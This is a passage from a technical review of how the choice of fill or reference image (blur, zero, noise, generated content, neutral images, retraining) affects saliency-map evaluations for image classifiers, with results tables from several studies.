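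Picard and colleagues computed SRG for twelve saliency methods with ten fills on ResNet-50, and the ranking of the methods still changed with the fill. They suggest that Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff found more stable rankings because that study tested only six methods and only fills that remove relatively little information. If so, SRG may work reasonably well for comparing mild fills with each other but fail when the comparison includes harsher ones.

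How badly SRG fails is less clear. An appendix of the paper describes it as being as unstable as deletion and insertion, but the paper also finds insertion fairly stable. The main text claims only that SRG doesn't entirely solve the problem, which seems the safer reading.

The linear case shows one reason why subtraction can't be a general remedy. Let $S_i$ be the sum of $w(x-a)$ over the $i$ pixels that the map ranks highest. After $i$ steps, the output is $f(x) - S_i$ in the deletion test and $f(a) + S_i$ in the insertion test. The difference is

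$$f(a) - f(x) + 2S_i$$

The first two terms are the same for every map, so the comparison between maps depends only on $S_i$, which still contains the fill. Subtraction cancels disturbances equal in both orders, but not the fill's effect on which pixels appear important. With weights 1 and 2, SRG therefore gives a better score to ranking pixel 2 first under zero fill and pixel 1 first under mid-grey, as deletion does.

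### Integrated gradients with different reference images

Integrated gradients don't hide regions, but the method needs a reference image that has much the same role as a substrate. It moves in small steps from the reference $x'$ to the photograph $x$ and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

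For a linear model this gives $w(x-x')$, the same value as occlusion with $x'$ as the fill. In any model, a pixel that matches the reference gets a value of zero.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how much the reference matters on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18. They compared the standard method with two variants that take a different route from the reference to the photograph. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with small gradients, and their own spectral version adds dominant structure before fine detail. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better:

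| Method | Zero (black) | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The standard method scored almost twice as high with the blurred reference as with the black one. Kim and colleagues stress that their spectral version had the highest average score and varied least, and the table supports this. But the ranking of the methods also changed with the reference. The guided version came first with the mean colour, though only by 0.007, and last with the blurred reference.

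These results don't show that blur is the best reference for integrated gradients. If the insertion half of the score starts from a blurred photograph, as is usual, the test favors maps made with a blurred reference because the reference matches the fill. Another possible reason for the improvement is that a black reference gives dark pixels little or no value, while a blurred copy can differ from the photograph at both dark and light details.

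The blurred reference can also miss features in smooth areas, because it matches the photograph there. Kim and colleagues describe a related "boundary artifact" in Xu and colleagues' blur-based method, whose maps tended to concentrate on the outlines of objects. Some of that emphasis could be correct, since a network may well use outlines.

A different variant proved less sensitive to several of the references. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested their method with twelve references on ResNet-101 and on EVA-02, a vision transformer. They report insertion and deletion scores, and also how well the highlighted area overlaps with the outline of the object:

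| Network | Reference | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Zero | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.132 |
| EVA-02 | Mean colour | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.123 |
| EVA-02 | Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.091 |
| EVA-02 | Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.564 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-101 | Zero | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-101 | Mean colour | 0.490 | 0.328 | 0.156 |
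| ResNet-101 | Uniform noise | 0.455 | 0.329 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-101 | Blurred copy | 0.478 | 0.337 | 0.154 |

Zero and the mean colour gave similar results on both networks. The blurred copy did slightly worse than zero on every measure, and reduced the overlap on EVA-02 by about a quarter. Uniform noise raised the insertion score and reduced the overlap on EVA-02, but lowered the score and increased the overlap on ResNet-101. A reference that suits one network may therefore be a poor choice for another.

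The way this variant calculates its scores may explain why black and the mean colour gave such similar results. At each step it divides the change in the network's output among the pixels according to their squared gradients. It doesn't multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the reference can still get a high value. But the reference determines which images the network processes along the way, which could explain why noise and blur had larger effects.

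Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other methods hold despite these differences because every method uses the same reference. This makes the conditions equal, but the ranking can still depend on which reference is used. In Kim and colleagues' table, all three methods share a reference within each column, yet their order changes from column to column.

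## Local means, generated content and other replacements

Each alternative to blur, noise and zero fill fixes one of their weaknesses but keeps another. Averaging a region removes its detail but leaves its colour. A generative model can remove an object without leaving a patch or a silhouette, but it tends to restore whatever the surroundings imply. Training the network on altered images reduces artifacts, but the maps then explain the newly trained network instead of the original.

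### The region's own average colour

HiPe, the method of Cooper and colleagues, fills each region with that region's average colour. It saves computing time by testing large regions first. On a 224-by-224-pixel image it works like this:

1. Divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid of cells, each 28 pixels wide. A region is a block of two by two cells, and neighbouring regions overlap by half, which gives 49 regions.
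2. Fill each region with its own average, run the model, and add any drop in the score to the map at that place. Ignore increases.
3. Find the midpoint between the lowest and highest values in the map. If the values run from 0 to 0.6, the midpoint is 0.3.
4. Halve the width of the regions and test only those that contain a value at or above the midpoint.
5. Repeat until the regions reach a minimum size.

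In Cooper and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, a map took just under a second. RISE took about 25 seconds and Extremal Perturbation 53.

They compared replacements using the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls on an object of the right class. The local mean did about 1% better than a Gaussian blur or a zero fill (which is the dataset's mean colour, since they standardised their images). They report this in one sentence, with no table, blur width or margin of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

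Another weakness of the pointing game, which Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, is that it rewards maps that match what a person would look at. If a network recognises a fridge partly by the microwave next to it, a map that correctly peaks on the microwave counts as a miss.

HiPe's regions have hard edges. When Cooper and colleagues softened them as RISE does, performance fell slightly. They suggest that researchers may favour smooth perturbations because such perturbations look better to people. The result comes from only one method, but it is evidence against the assumption that soft edges always reduce artifacts.

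A local mean removes all variation inside the region, including coarse patterns. Stripes that repeat every 64 pixels lose all their contrast in a 64-pixel region, whereas a blur with a $\sigma$ of 10 leaves 62% of it. Unlike a blur, the mean also uses only pixels from inside the region.

Replacing a region with its local mean does not change its average colour. If the region is a 64-pixel red square on a grey background, the blur leaves 77% of the square's colour and the local mean leaves all of it. In a linear model, the drop in output is the sum of $w(x-\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the region's average, and this is zero for any evenly coloured region. The local mean is therefore poor at detecting a model's reliance on colour, as blur is, and can be slightly worse.

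HiPe's subdivision probably adds to the problem. A large region often contains both the object and some background, so averaging at least changes the object's colour. Smaller regions may lie entirely inside the object, where averaging changes little. The finer levels of the map then mainly highlight edges and detail.

HiPe also hides only one place at a time. If a microwave and an oven are each enough for the label "kitchen", hiding either one has no effect, and both get a value near zero.

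### Content from a generative model

A generative model can fill a hole with content that fits the rest of the image, much as photo-editing software removes a passer-by from a beach. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used this to approximate the average over everything that could plausibly fill a region:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\left[p(c \mid x_r, x_{\setminus r})\right]$$

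Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the visible part of the image, $c$ is the class, and $x_r$ is one possible content for the hidden region $r$, supplied by the generative model.

FIDO looks for the smallest region that keeps the class score high. It starts by giving each cell of a 56-by-56 grid a 0.5 probability of staying visible. At each step it draws several on-off masks from these probabilities, fills the hidden cells, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. After 300 steps, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, the probabilities form the saliency map.

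Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on a ResNet and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used two measures, both based on the smallest box around the map's important pixels. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which this box doesn't overlap well enough with a person's box around the object. The Saliency Metric crops the photograph to the box, enlarges it and runs the classifier on the result:

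$$\log\max(A,\,0.05) - \log p$$

$A$ is the share of the image inside the box, and $p$ is the probability of the class on the enlarged crop. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur, $\sigma$ = 10 | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of visible pixels nearby | 46.7% | 0.543 |
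| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The last two fills come from generative neural networks, and the GAN produces the more realistic images. The GAN fill was by far the best on the Saliency Metric and the worst on localisation. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps mark only the few pixels the classifier needs, so the bounding box drawn from them is often much smaller than the object. The Saliency Metric uses no fill, so the GAN's advantage on it can't come from a match between the fill used to make the map and the fill used to test it.

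Still, both measures are crude. A box that always covers the central half of the image does better than five of the six fills on each measure, with a localisation error of 46.9% and a Saliency Metric of 0.414.

The average of nearby visible pixels did well for such a simple fill. Unlike HiPe's local mean, it doesn't use the hidden pixels, so it preserves the region's colour only if the surroundings share it.

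Part of FIDO's improvement over earlier methods comes from its search rather than its fill. On 1,000 images, Fong and Vedaldi's search with a blurred fill had a Saliency Metric of 1.097 (lower is better), while FIDO reached 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with the GAN. A generator needs a clear split between visible and hidden pixels, so using the GAN in the older search meant thresholding the soft mask, and the scores ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold.

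### How well generated content removes an object

In work first posted in 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well four kinds of fill remove an object from an image. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, filled the hole and ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the results. The classifier had correctly labelled 92.3% of the intact photographs. Without the bird, it still gave the correct label for 26.4% of the photographs filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise.

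These results are some of the clearest evidence that blur leaves usable information in a region. Grey fill removed the bird's colours but left its silhouette, while the generator removed both. Noise lowered accuracy the most even though the bird's shape stayed visible, so part of the drop may have come from noise artifacts disrupting the classifier's use of the background. In their summary, Agarwal and Nguyen describe both blurred and greyed birds as three times more recognisable than generated fills, but the ratio for grey is only 1.5.

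They also blurred whole photographs with a $\sigma$ of 10 and found an average probability of 0.32 for the correct class across 2,000 images. Brunke, Agrawal and George reported a probability near 0 for the same blur width. The two groups may have implemented the filter differently or used different kinds of photographs. Still, the higher figure is another reason to check a blur on the images it will be applied to.

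Generated content can reduce artifacts, as an example with a photograph of a freight car shows. The classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832 on the original photograph. When LIME greyed out much of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. It fell much less when the same areas were filled with generated background.

Agarwal and Nguyen used the generator in LIME, occlusion with a sliding patch, and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method. The resulting maps were at least as accurate as the originals on ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365. In preliminary tests, the generator alone didn't improve Fong and Vedaldi's method, so Agarwal and Nguyen also simplified its search. The simplified search starts with nothing hidden and hides two more cells at a time until the class probability falls to chance.

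Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with Chang and colleagues about whether a generator should fill in a small region or everything around it. Chang and colleagues preferred to keep a small region and fill in the rest, because deleting a small region produced more artifacts in their maps. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the same generator did badly at this task. When given only a bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. It replaced the bird convincingly when given the background, a task closer to its training. A better generator might remove this difference, but in both studies the map depends on what the generator can draw.

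Generated content also takes longer to produce. Agarwal and Nguyen report that filling a 512-by-512-pixel image takes 0.2 seconds. At that speed, the fills alone would take about two minutes for an occlusion map with 625 positions and 27 minutes for a RISE map with 8,000 masks, though smaller images need less time.

### The husky and the snow

Picard and colleagues object that a generator can restore the evidence that was hidden. They use a well-known example in which a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a saliency method hides some of the snow, the generator paints more snow. If the method hides the dog, the generator paints snow there too, which strengthens the evidence for "husky".

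Suppose the score for "husky" is the share of the photograph that shows snow, and that snow covers 70% of the photograph and a dog covers the rest. Hiding a patch of snow that covers 10% of the image lowers the score to 0.6 with a black fill, but leaves it at 0.7 with generated snow. Replacing the whole dog with generated snow raises the score to 1. A map made with the generator would therefore give the snow a value of zero and mark the dog as evidence against "husky", even though the score depends only on the snow.

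A more realistic generator won't necessarily solve this, because snow is the most plausible content for a hole in a snowy field. Filling a region with generated content measures what the region contributes beyond what its surroundings imply, so each patch of snow counts as redundant. Someone who wants to find out whether the network relies on snow needs to measure what the score depends on instead. Agarwal and Nguyen's bird experiment doesn't test this case, because it always removed the object and kept the background.

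The same problem affects objects if the hidden region is too small. When a sliding patch covered part of the freight car, the generator completed the car. A large object can therefore get low values everywhere, as it can with blur. But a generator has no access to the hidden pixels, so it can remove a large, smooth object if the mask covers all of it, whereas a blur would leave most of the object in place.

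Picard and colleagues also show how generated fill affects deletion tests. They took two maps of the same photograph, one of which selected pixels at random. After a generator filled the selected pixels, both images showed the same content again, so both maps would get the same deletion score. A bad map can therefore score as well as a better one when the generator restores the deleted content.

### A fill that the network treats as empty

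Picard and colleagues conclude that the fill used in tests should depend on the model but not on the photograph. People see a grey patch as missing content, but a network may react to it. Picard and colleagues therefore search for an image that produces no activity in the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

Any image is a sum of waves with different strengths and positions. Picard and colleagues fix the strengths $r$ at their average over the dataset, which makes the result resemble natural images in its mix of coarse and fine patterns. They then adjust only the positions $\varphi$:

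$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\left\lVert f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves into an image, and $f_\ell$ gives the penultimate layer's activations for that image. If the activations are all zero, the class scores come only from constants in the last layer. The saliency test pastes parts of the generated image over the photograph.

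By Picard and colleagues' two measures, this fill removed more information than the existing ones and stayed closer to the training data. It also contains nothing from the photograph, so it doesn't leak information as blur does or repaint the snow.

The measurements favour this fill by design, though. One uses the strength of the class scores, which are close to constant once the penultimate activations are zero. The other uses the distance between activations, which for an all-zero vector is the size of the smallest activation vector among the training images. A test that doesn't use the same activations would be more convincing.

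Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search is also not guaranteed to find the best image. Even a perfect result would be neutral only as a complete image. A saliency test inserts part of it into a photograph, and the border between the two can activate filters that neither image activates alone.

The fill is also specific to one network. Picard and colleagues made such images for nine ImageNet models and found that the images varied greatly between models, so a comparison between two networks would need two different fills. Making the fill requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be done when only the model's outputs are available.

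### Blurred noise and a choice of fills

*Hide and Seek*, by Tokas and colleagues, includes a fill that combines two common ones, noise and blur. The method draws random noise, blurs it with a $\sigma$ of 20 pixels and pastes the result over the concept. None of the region's colour survives, because the blur is applied to the noise and not to the photograph. The blur also removes the speckle that makes ordinary noise look unnatural.

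With these settings, however, the result is almost a black fill. The noise has a standard deviation of 20 around black, so after clipping it averages only about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The wide blur then reduces the variation between pixels to less than a quarter of one level, leaving a uniform patch with sharp edges. This patch has the main weaknesses of zero fill, including that it barely changes content that is already black and so can miss its importance.

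Uniform noise over the full range would become an equally flat mid-grey. A narrower blur with a $\sigma$ of 3 would leave soft variation of about 7 levels, which might look more like a real surface.

The method can avoid a poor match between fill and content because it tries seven fills on each image and keeps the best. One fill is white, which contrasts strongly with dark content such as dark hair. Another rotates the region's hue to the opposite colour without changing its brightness, and so changes the colour information that blur and the local mean preserve.

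This flexibility makes scores harder to compare. If the method blurs a smile but blacks out a necktie, the difference between their scores may come from the fills. The vision-language model that selects the fill could also select one that adds a misleading change.

Tokas and colleagues compared their rankings of concepts with rankings obtained by hiding annotated regions. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 for three networks, and no competing method exceeded 0.32. On the everyday scenes of COCO-Stuff, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.34, and the lead over competing methods was smaller.

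The reference rankings use zero fill, so Tokas and colleagues added a test that doesn't use those rankings. They put a coloured block, with one colour per class, into a growing share of the training images. As a network comes to rely on the block, the importance of real concepts should fall. The scores tracked this shift well, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. These results support the method as a whole, but they aren't reported separately for each fill, so they don't show whether blurred noise, or the choice between fills, improves anything.

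### Training on altered images

An alternative to changing the fill is to retrain the network on the altered images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduced a test that does this, called ROAR (Remove And Retrain). ROAR removes the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the saliency method scores. Because the new network has seen the fill throughout training, a drop in accuracy is less likely to be a reaction to an unfamiliar patch.

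The drawback of retraining is that the new network can learn to use other evidence. Suppose every dog in a dataset wears a collar, and the original network recognises dogs by the collar alone. A correct map marks the collar. After ROAR removes the collars, the new network learns to recognise fur and is just as accurate, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues note that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR's results as indicating more about which features matter in the dataset than about which ones a particular model uses.

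The shape of the filled region can also carry information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map marks birds precisely, zero fill leaves a bird-shaped hole in every bird photograph, and the new network can learn that shape.

ROAR seems to favour smooth maps as well. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than a more detailed method on CIFAR-10, but smoothing the detailed maps removed the difference. A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test, ROAD. One likely reason is that removing pixels by a smooth map takes out whole areas, while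 using a detailed map leaves scattered pixels from which a network can reconstruct what is missing.

Retraining for every map takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight saliency methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each. This required training 120 networks, too many to repeat the test on ImageNet.

Brocki and Chung need to train only one network, because they remove random pixels and squares during training instead of the pixels that a map selects. The removed areas don't depend on the class, so the network can't learn the label from their shape.

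But training on partly covered images can also change what the network relies on. If a network diagnoses X-rays from a hospital's printed marker, covering the marker in some training images encourages it to learn other signs of the disease. A map of the new network might then show little reliance on the marker even if the network already in use depends on it. The approach is safest when developers train the network this way from the start and deploy that same network, so that the maps explain the model people use.
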